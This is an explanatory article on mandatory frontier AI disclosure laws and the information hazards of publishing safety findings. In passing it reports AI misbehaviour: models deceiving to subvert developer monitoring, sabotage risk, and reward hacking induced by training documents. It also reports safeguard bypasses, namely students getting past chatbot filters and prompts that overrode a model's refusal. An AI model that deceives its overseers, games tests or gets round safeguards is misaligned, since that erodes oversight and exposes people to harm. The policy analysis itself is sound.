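# Information hazards and race effects of mandatory frontier AI disclosures

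## What developers must publish and what they may withhold

Mandatory frontier AI disclosure laws require companies that train the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office which serious dangers they have looked for in a model, what they have done about them, and when something has gone badly wrong. California enacted the first such American law in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice cover many of the same disclosures.

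The case for such duties starts with developers knowing far more about their own models than outsiders do. After vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened an expert group, which compared the situation to the tobacco industry's hiding its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the eventual California law for legislators, repeats the comparison. The major developers were by then publishing safety documents voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore made reporting compulsory, and had to decide who should see which information.

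### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places basic duties on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, and heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for the most serious dangers, from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

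Fixed numbers like these quickly become outdated and can cover too few models or too many. The Assembly committee warned that as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need less computing. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules worried about covering too many models. They wrote the rules for some 5 to 15 companies but cited estimates that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

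A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harmful acts such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Testers might ask the model laboratory troubleshooting questions, for instance, or have it try to break into a practice network. The state laws cover extreme harms. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

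The definition excludes risks from a model giving out information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. An evaluator therefore has to assess what the model adds to public sources. Specialists call this uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from a given model or piece of information.

Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model's dangerous capabilities, or keep those capabilities from causing harm. Developers filter questions and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and train models to refuse certain requests. They also guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training that turn inputs into outputs, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters.

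### Three kinds of information, three audiences

Capability results record what a model can or cannot do, such as whether it answered a set of virology questions as well as an expert. Safeguard weaknesses are specific ways in which a safeguard fails, such as a style of phrasing that gets past a filter. They include weaknesses the developer has already fixed. Incident details are the facts of a particular event, including what the model did, who was affected and how it happened.

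The same piece of work can yield more than one of these. In a classroom exercise at MIT that the Assembly committee cited, students explored whether chatbots could help people without special training make pandemic-capable pathogens. Within an hour, they had got around the chatbots' safeguards and had a list of four candidate pathogens, with protocols. The finding that the chatbots could help is a capability result, while the trick that defeated the safeguards is a weakness. The committee could report the first to legislators without describing the second.

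A disclosure can have three kinds of readers. Attackers look for ways to do harm. Rivals are competing developers and states that regard AI as a contest with other states. Overseers check whether a developer is behaving responsibly, and they include regulators, legislators, independent researchers, journalists and ordinary citizens. A document on a public website reaches all three groups. A confidential filing keeps out attackers and rivals unless someone leaks or steals it, but it also keeps out every overseer who does not work for the government.

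### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its central public document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, follow and post on its website. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

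Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Capability results therefore reach the public in summary, but a developer can comply without releasing its test questions or transcripts of the model's answers.

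The law does not list safeguard weaknesses as a separate item that developers must disclose. The Assembly committee told legislators that the transparency report would include evaluations of how well the mitigations work, but the shorter list in the enacted law omits these evaluations. A weakness would become public only if the developer treated it as part of the results of a risk assessment and chose to keep it in the summary.

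The developer may also redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. Redacting trade secrets mainly keeps information from rivals, redacting for cybersecurity or public safety mainly keeps it from attackers, and redacting for national security can do either. The developer decides what is necessary without asking the state first, but it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the full text for five years. SB 53 sets out no procedure for officials to obtain that text. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies.

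A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is one check on what developers publish and withhold, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not breach it. Whistleblower protections are another. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may take concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and their employer may not retaliate.

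The public learns only a large frontier developer's general approach to catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, which the developer describes in its published framework. The developer must send a summary of any assessment of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries can cover models not yet released to customers, which makes them the most forward-looking information that California collects about frontier AI.

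Incidents go to the same Office. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. Where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The legal definition of such an incident is narrow:

- access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
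- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these requires no actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed as a result, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. A report needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and a note on whether internal use was involved, so even the officials who read it may learn little about how the event happened.

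SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, so members of the public cannot get them by request. The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law also requires an annual report, due from 1 January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that the Office has reviewed. This report formally goes to the legislature and the governor, but the Assembly committee described it as a public summary that would not reveal which developer an incident concerned.

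### How the California law became more confidential

Much of this confidentiality was added late, according to the successive official digests in *SB 53* (2025), a bill-tracking page by the news organisation CalMatters. An earlier version required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" setting out their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version instead requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" the framework's subjects. The earlier version also required independent audits from 2030, with a summary sent to the Attorney General. The final version drops both requirements and makes the Office of Emergency Services, rather than the Attorney General, the recipient of incident reports.

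Amendments dated 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the bill became law, removed a requirement that developers publish their assessments of models they used internally. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly committee listed this removal among the changes that had narrowed the bill, and noted that summaries would go to the Office in confidence instead. The list also included narrower incident categories and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

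The committee's only stated reason for the whole list was to address opposition concerns. It did not argue that publishing internal assessments would help attackers or speed up a race, so the history is weak evidence that legislators had weighed either danger and found it serious. The committee did see value in the new filings, noting that transparency reports cover only released models and that the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

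### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments align the Act with SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027.

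The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely matches California's law, with some important differences. It requires the same framework and transparency report, allows redactions on the same grounds, and imposes the same duties to justify redactions and keep the full text for five years. But a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject of its framework, a stricter requirement than California's "approaches". The bill also sets a different deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

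Developers send reports to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. They also send it summaries of internal-use assessments every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's freedom of information law, and the exemption still applies to any report that the office sends to another government body. The first annual report with anonymised incident information is due on 1 January 2028.

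The boundary between public and confidential information in New York may also change without new legislation. The office can make rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information from after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. California's legislature gave no agency a comparable power over what developers publish.

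### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Developers do not have to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise follows the other two states on transparency reports, redactions and quarterly internal-use summaries. Incident reports are due within 72 hours and go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. All of these filings are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The first annual report with anonymised incident data is due by 1 January 2029. The Act also adds a requirement that large developers provide the summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, so that others can more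 easily verify claims about a model.

The larger addition is that, from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, this is the first such duty in American law. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and limiting notes and copies.

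Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. Regulators also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same kinds of redaction there. As written, the law therefore lets a private auditor see more than the state does. The drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes hold an unredacted report, because they exempted such copies from freedom of information requests, but the law doesn't require developers to provide one.

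### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. Those that sign the Code must adopt a safety framework, notify the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, and report to it how they have assessed and reduced each model's risks.

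These filings can reveal more than anything the American states require. Under the chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a framework sets out the company's risk tiers, what makes a risk acceptable, and which mitigations each tier calls for. The framework must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include supporting assumptions. This forecast would greatly interest a competitor. The AI Office must follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act when handling what it receives.

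In Europe, a developer files its full framework with an official. Signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the model reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove whatever would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. In the three American states, a developer publishes its framework by default and must justify what it leaves out.

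Developers report serious incidents to the authorities by deadlines that depend on the type of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day period. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to make companies less reluctant to report.

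| Information | What the public receives | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | States: the framework, less redactions. EU: a summarised version, where necessary | States: the published version. EU: the full framework |
| Capability results for a released model | States: summaries from large developers, less redactions. EU: a summarised report, where necessary | States: the published version. EU: a report on each model |
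| Safeguard weaknesses | No separate duty in the states; they may appear in summarised results. EU signatories may remove them | No separate duty in the states; they may appear in incident reports or internal-use summaries |
| Risks from internal use | States: the general approach, in the framework | States: confidential summaries, by default every three months |
| Incident details | States: anonymised annual totals, from 2027 (California), 2028 (New York) and 2029 (Illinois) | California: within 15 days. New York and Illinois: within 72 hours. All three: within 24 hours if danger is imminent. EU: deadline varies with the harm |
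| Compliance audit | Illinois: a summary and a redacted report, from 2028 | Illinois: the redacted report |
| Redacted passages | States: a description and justification | States: no automatic access; the developer keeps the text for five years |

### Federal law

By the summer of 2026, Congress had not overridden these state duties. The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard that would override state rules. Two earlier attempts to do this through legislation failed, according to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026). When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling"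 to pass something similar, Capitol News Illinois reported.

California and New York may each accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of their own incident reporting, though developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. This would not change what developers must publish in either state. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace its whole Act, but only if that standard includes comparable independent audits.

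### Two objections to publication

All four regimes use tiered disclosure, giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same matter. Companies and academics have proposed finer tiers, and critics complain that the public already sees too little. Those who want less public disclosure rely mainly on two arguments.

One argument against mandatory disclosure is that it could help attackers. Philosophers and security researchers use the term information hazard for a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Someone with bad intentions might learn from a published capability result that a model is worth using, or which of several models to try. They might learn from a published weakness how to bypass a safeguard, or from a full account of an incident how to repeat it. The argument depends on attackers learning something from the disclosure that they would not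 have found anyway, and on that knowledge making them more likely to succeed.

The other argument concerns race effects, which are changes in how fast or how carefully rivals develop AI, caused by what they learn about one another. A company that reads a competitor's results may discover that it is behind and cut its own testing short to catch up. A government may read the same document and decide that its national industry needs more money and fewer rules. The argument depends on rivals learning something new from disclosures about where they stand, and responding with more speed or less care.

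## What makes a disclosure an information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition includes information that might spread, it covers confidential filings made under a disclosure law, which someone could leak or steal, as well as documents on a public website.

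The definition is very broad, since almost any fact about a powerful technology might help somebody do harm. Calling a passage an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are. He thought that in many cases it is best to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms.

### Data, ideas, attention, templates and signals

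Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. Five of his types apply to AI safety reports. The example lines in the table are invented.

| Type | Where the danger lies | A line that could appear in a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details that someone can use directly | "This prompt got past our chemical weapons filter in 19 of 20 attempts," followed by the prompt |
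| Idea hazard | A general approach, without the details | "Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts defeated the filter" |
| Attention hazard | A pointer to a potent option, even one that is already known | "Of eight kinds of cyberattack, the model helped beginners most with ransomware" |
| Template hazard | A way of working that others can copy | "One agent looked for weak points, a second wrote the attack code and a third checked it" |
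| Signalling hazard | What a statement or action reveals about the person making it | "We have removed the results of one of our five biology tests to protect public safety" |

Data hazards are the easiest to recognise, and cutting the details often removes them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, notes that evaluation transcripts, the full records of what testers asked and what the model answered, can help outside evaluators check a developer's reported results but may contain hazardous information. The paper suggests redacting sensitive material that is not central to the results, or giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

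An idea is harder to leave out of a disclosure, because it may be the finding itself. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can make others more likely to try it and succeed. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly warns against turning a theoretical gap in DNA-synthesis screening into an actual biological hazard, because a demonstration may add to the danger the theory has already created. For AI testing, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies a common interest in some research on assessing dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

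Attention hazards arise because an attacker has many ways to do harm and limited time to compare them. A report that ranks the options does some of the comparison for the attacker, even if every option is in a textbook. Redaction can create a signalling hazard because, as Bostrom pointed out, someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. The state laws require developers to describe their redactions, and a careful attacker could learn from those descriptions which subject a developer considered too dangerous to discuss. The descriptions also let an overseer question the redactions.

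### Other reasons to redact

Bostrom's full list includes threats to a firm's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment, because he counted harm to anybody, including the owner of the information. The term is more useful for judging what a developer may keep from the public if it covers only harm to other people. A developer may want to remove a passage because it contains a trade secret, such as a training method that competitors would copy, because it would embarrass the company by revealing careless testing, or because a regulator or an injured customer could use it as evidence in court. The company bears the immediate loss in each of these cases, and the public may well benefit from learning about careless testing or a broken law.

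The three American state laws let developers redact trade secrets but don't list embarrassment or legal exposure as grounds for redaction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, similarly argues that developers will largely have to accept the reputational and legal risks of scrutiny, and that redactions should not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable.

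One passage can raise several of these concerns at once. A method for getting unusually strong performance from a model may be both a trade secret and a help to attackers. Embarrassment can also harm the public indirectly if it makes people less candid. Bostrom cited a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. A developer may likewise record fewer doubts if it expects to publish all of them.

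Outsiders can rarely check the reason for a redaction, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a case in which one outsider could. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received the unredacted text of a report on whether one of Anthropic's Claude models might sabotage work or oversight. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, attributing four of the cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought these labels were broadly fair, but it considered one of the four passages commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and it thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security.

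METR judged that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. This is only one report, from a company that voluntarily allowed an outside review, but it shows that a developer can redact mostly for commercial reasons even in a document about catastrophic risk.

A developer could also claim an information hazard when its real motive is one of the others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for such hazards may become a cover for selective openness, and proposes that a named committee sign a five-part justification for each restriction. The committee would have to state:

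- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- what level of disclosure it has chosen;
- when, or under what condition, it will reconsider.

If any part is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. The second part is the hardest to complete because it requires estimating harm that has not happened.

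### Estimating the added harm

A simple calculation makes the components of that estimate explicit:

**Added harm = change in (attempts × chance of success) × harm per success − harm that defenders avert**

Here "change" means the difference between outcomes with the disclosure and without it. Suppose that, without the disclosure, attackers would make ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. That gives an average of 0.1 successes a year. If the disclosure draws attention to the method and leads to five more attempts a year, the average rises to 0.15. If it instead supplies a detail that doubles each attempt's chance of success, the average rises to 0.2.

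A disclosure that does both leads to fifteen attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, or 0.3 expected successes. The increase of 0.2 is larger than the separate increases of 0.05 and 0.1 combined, because the newcomers also benefit from the detail. A report that names the most promising method and explains how to carry it out can therefore be worse than two reports that each do one of these things for different methods.

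Suppose each successful attack would injure 100 people. Publishing the detail would then add ten expected injuries a year if nothing else changed. But defenders read the report too, and publication may prompt them to make a repair. If the repair stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it averts ten expected injuries a year and cancels the increase. A repair that stops more than half would make publishing the detail safer than withholding it.

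Secrecy can seriously hinder defenders. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. Wider access might have corrected the error sooner.

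The calculation also assumes that the extra attempts don't replace others, but an attacker may switch to the new method from another one. If the five extra attempts at 1% come from people who would otherwise have used a method with a 5% chance of success, the disclosure adds 0.05 expected successes and removes 0.25. The public is then better off unless a success with the new method does at least five times as much harm as one with the old method.

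Harm per success can vary by far more than that. Lewis and colleagues compare the toxin with a 2001 Australian experiment on mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. They saw the toxin's worst plausible use as a weapon of terror. In the mousepox experiment, researchers added a gene that let the virus kill vaccinated mice. The same change to smallpox might defeat the human vaccine, which Lewis and colleagues considered a threat to civilisation. When the potential harm is that large, even a tiny increase in the chance of success can outweigh a large benefit elsewhere.

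Nobody can supply reliable numbers for most real disclosures. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about the size of a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. This argument is stronger for information that might contribute to a pandemic than for an ordinary software flaw, where the damage is limited and delay leaves defenders exposed. Even without good numbers, anyone who uses the calculation to claim a hazard must say whether they expect more attempts, better attempts or worse consequences.

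### What attackers could learn anyway

The risk a disclosure adds depends on counterfactual availability, meaning whether readers could have learned the fact anyway, and how soon. The detail that doubled ten attackers' chances added 0.1 expected successes a year. If eight of the ten had already known it, publication would have helped only the other two and added 0.02 a year. If none had known it but all would have found it three months later, publication would have added 0.025 in total, because the advantage would have lasted only a quarter of a year.

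Whether a disclosure is hazardous depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if they are few and highly skilled, defenders can share easily discovered facts widely, since such attackers probably know them or will soon work them out. Their advice is different when there are many unskilled attackers. Many of these would never make even an easy discovery on their own, so publishing it can be risky. The fact that information is already public therefore doesn't fully justify disclosing it, because a virologist can find a fact in a specialist journal more easily than someone who doesn't know what to search for.

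Availability also depends on what else the attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down. Information that can replace a scarce resource, such as trained staff or money, may also help an attacker more than information that adds to what they already have.

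AI developers and legislators already use counterfactual tests, such as California's exclusion for publicly accessible information, but mostly for models. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. These tests measure the uplift from using the model. A test for disclosures has to measure what the published document adds for someone who may already be able to use the model. The two can differ greatly. For example, a model might help an attacker a great deal, while a report saying so adds nothing the attacker couldn't learn by using the model for an afternoon.

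### The al-Qaeda memo

The most frequently cited attention hazard comes from a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce the main passages in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" through its frequent warnings that they were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

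The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said both computers had been stolen from Atef's office. Cullison published the text in *The Atlantic* in 2004, and the version in circulation is an abridged English extract.

This evidence is unusually direct because an attacker describes in private what caught his interest. Al-Qaeda began a small weapons programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Lewis and colleagues therefore cite American concern about bioterrorism as the prompt for the programme. In an older example they give, Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own.

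But the memo does not establish that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored such weapons. Al-Zawahiri named no particular warning. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda had had a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. American warnings may have steered an existing interest towards biological weapons, or led al-Qaeda to pursue them sooner.

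Attention also did not give al-Qaeda the ability to carry out an attack. The memo recommended finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. The Pakistani microbiologist the group recruited failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion ended the project in late 2001. Accounts differ on how far the group got. One published by Harvard's Belfer Center calls the anthrax project sophisticated and says that al-Zawahiri ran it personally, while the Combating Terrorism Center article emphasises the failures to recruit scientists with access to microbe collections. In the calculation, the warnings probably added an attempt with a low chance of success.

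The case also only partly fits Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. Al-Zawahiri was interested in the claim that such weapons were simple to make. Pita and Gunaratna describe large-scale production of anthrax spores as difficult even for military programmes, and Aum Shinrikyo, with ample money and equipment, managed to spread only a harmless vaccine strain. Part of what attracted al-Qaeda was therefore an exaggeration. An AI developer could make the same mistake by overstating how easily a beginner could build a weapon with its model. It could avoid this through more careful wording, without withholding any finding.

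### Hard cases

A developer might publish only a statement that its new model has crossed the company's threshold for dangerous biological capability. The statement gives no method, but attackers can learn from it that serious help is possible and which company's model can provide it. That makes it an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, and the main risk is that more people attempt attacks. If the model is on sale, an attacker still has to defeat its safeguards. If it has not left the company, an attacker can't use it without stealing it, and learns only that something similar may soon appear elsewhere. Meanwhile, health agencies and DNA suppliers gain time to prepare. Whether the risk outweighs this benefit depends on whether attackers respond to such announcements, which is an empirical question. The statement may be more useful to a rival developer, which can compare it with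 results from its own models.

A score on a public benchmark, a set of test questions that anyone can download, is usually a weaker hazard. If the model is also available, anyone can run the test and get roughly the same result, so counterfactual availability is high. A small attention hazard remains, because a table of scores saves an attacker the work of comparing models. A score is more hazardous if the developer ran the test with the model's safeguards switched off, because customers can't reproduce it and it indicates how much an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

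Reporting that a model lacks a dangerous capability is often harmless, and may even reduce the number of attempts by convincing attackers that the model is no use to them. But a detailed negative result can help attackers. If they read that a model guided beginners through every stage of a task except one, they learn which stage they need help with from another source, and may turn to a competitor's model. A short statement that the model fell below the threshold avoids most of this, but gives overseers less with which to check the claim. The finding may also be wrong if the testers did not try hard enough to bring the capability out. The danger is then false reassurance, which falls outside Bostrom's definition because it covers only true information.

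In the last case, a disclosure might teach a later AI model the behaviour it describes. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include published descriptions of how AI systems could deceive people or escape control. In early 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task properly. They trained models on invented documents asserting that Claude often does this. The documents gave no worked examples to imitate, yet the largest model's rate of reward hacking roughly doubled. Training on documents that asserted the opposite lowered it.

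Bostrom's template hazard comes closest to describing this effect, since he observed that people can imitate a model of behaviour without noticing. But the usual way of assessing information hazards assumes an attacker who reads a document and decides to act on it, and there may be no such attacker here. The effect also doesn't depend much on whether the claims are true, since the experiment used invented ones.

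A single safety report is unlikely to cause this change, because it took so much text. The larger set of documents came to about 112 million words, and most of the change had appeared after roughly 44 million, which equals 440 reports of 100,000 words each, all making the same point. News stories and commentary could multiply the text about a well-known incident, though. Hu and colleagues also found that Anthropic's standard later training, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, removed the increase. Developers can apply such training, or leave the documents out of the training data, without stopping people from reading them.

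## Whether publishing capability results helps attackers

The argument that published capability results help attackers has four premises:

- attackers, or people who might become attackers, learn about the result;
- it tells them something they did not know and would not soon have found out;
- they can act on it;
- defenders gain less from it than attackers do.

All four conditions have to hold for publication to do net harm in this way. The argument may apply to some lines of a safety report but not others.

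Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a framework for judging whether a publication favours attack or defence by comparing how much it helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. The framework is theoretical and includes no data on actual attackers. It also concerns AI research, where a publication may include code or a trained model, so some of its warnings apply only weakly to a safety report that contains neither.

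### Attackers as readers

Al-Qaeda's interest in American warnings about biological weapons suggests that some attackers listen to what their opponents say in public. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether attackers would learn from an AI safety report depends on how attentive they are, how much they understand, and how the developer presents the material. A lone extremist probably won't read a system card, the long technical document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, but a state intelligence service will presumably read all of it.

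Attackers can learn a disclosure's main findings from the news without reading the disclosure. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article calling for more openness from AI companies, repeats warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI that frontier models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create biological weapons. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that attackers will learn the headline findings. With the tables and appendices, that assumption holds mainly for skilled and well-funded attackers, although chatbots that summarise long documents narrow the gap between them and other attackers.

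### Learning that and learning how

Readers learn from a capability result that a model can do something, which is usually much less useful than knowing how. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. This range depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. A statement that a model gives useful help with virology offers none of these. It might mainly help people who would use the model effectively but had not thought of trying it.

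Sometimes, though, knowing that a result is possible is most of what someone needs to reproduce it. HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of mathematical symmetry would make HAWK easier to break, but they had not found one that an attacker could use. Other cryptographers would have known what to look for from a single sentence announcing that someone had found one.

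Developers may also reveal useful techniques when they explain how they obtained a result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model at first would not work on the widely used cipher AES, writing that any improvement on existing attacks was impossible. The paper prints the messages that got the model to continue, typing errors included. They show anyone with a comparable model that an early refusal may reflect pessimism rather than inability. This also helps honest evaluators, who might otherwise report that a model lacks a capability it has.

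An early dispute over publishing AI work arose in 2019, when OpenAI announced the text-generating model GPT-2 but withheld the larger trained versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk by the most capable wrongdoers alone, since many others have less talent and computing power. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

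A legislature writing a disclosure law decides for every large developer at once. It can't treat one company's report as harmless just because other companies' reports contain similar facts, if the same law made those companies publish them.

### What developers publish about biology tests

A developer can announce that a model has crossed a biological risk threshold without naming the pathogen or laboratory protocol used in the test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) recommends this as a minimum. It proposes that, where publishing more detail would be dangerous, companies give their full methods and results to government AI safety institutes, which would write summaries for the public. AI companies have also proposed reporting tiers for biology tests.

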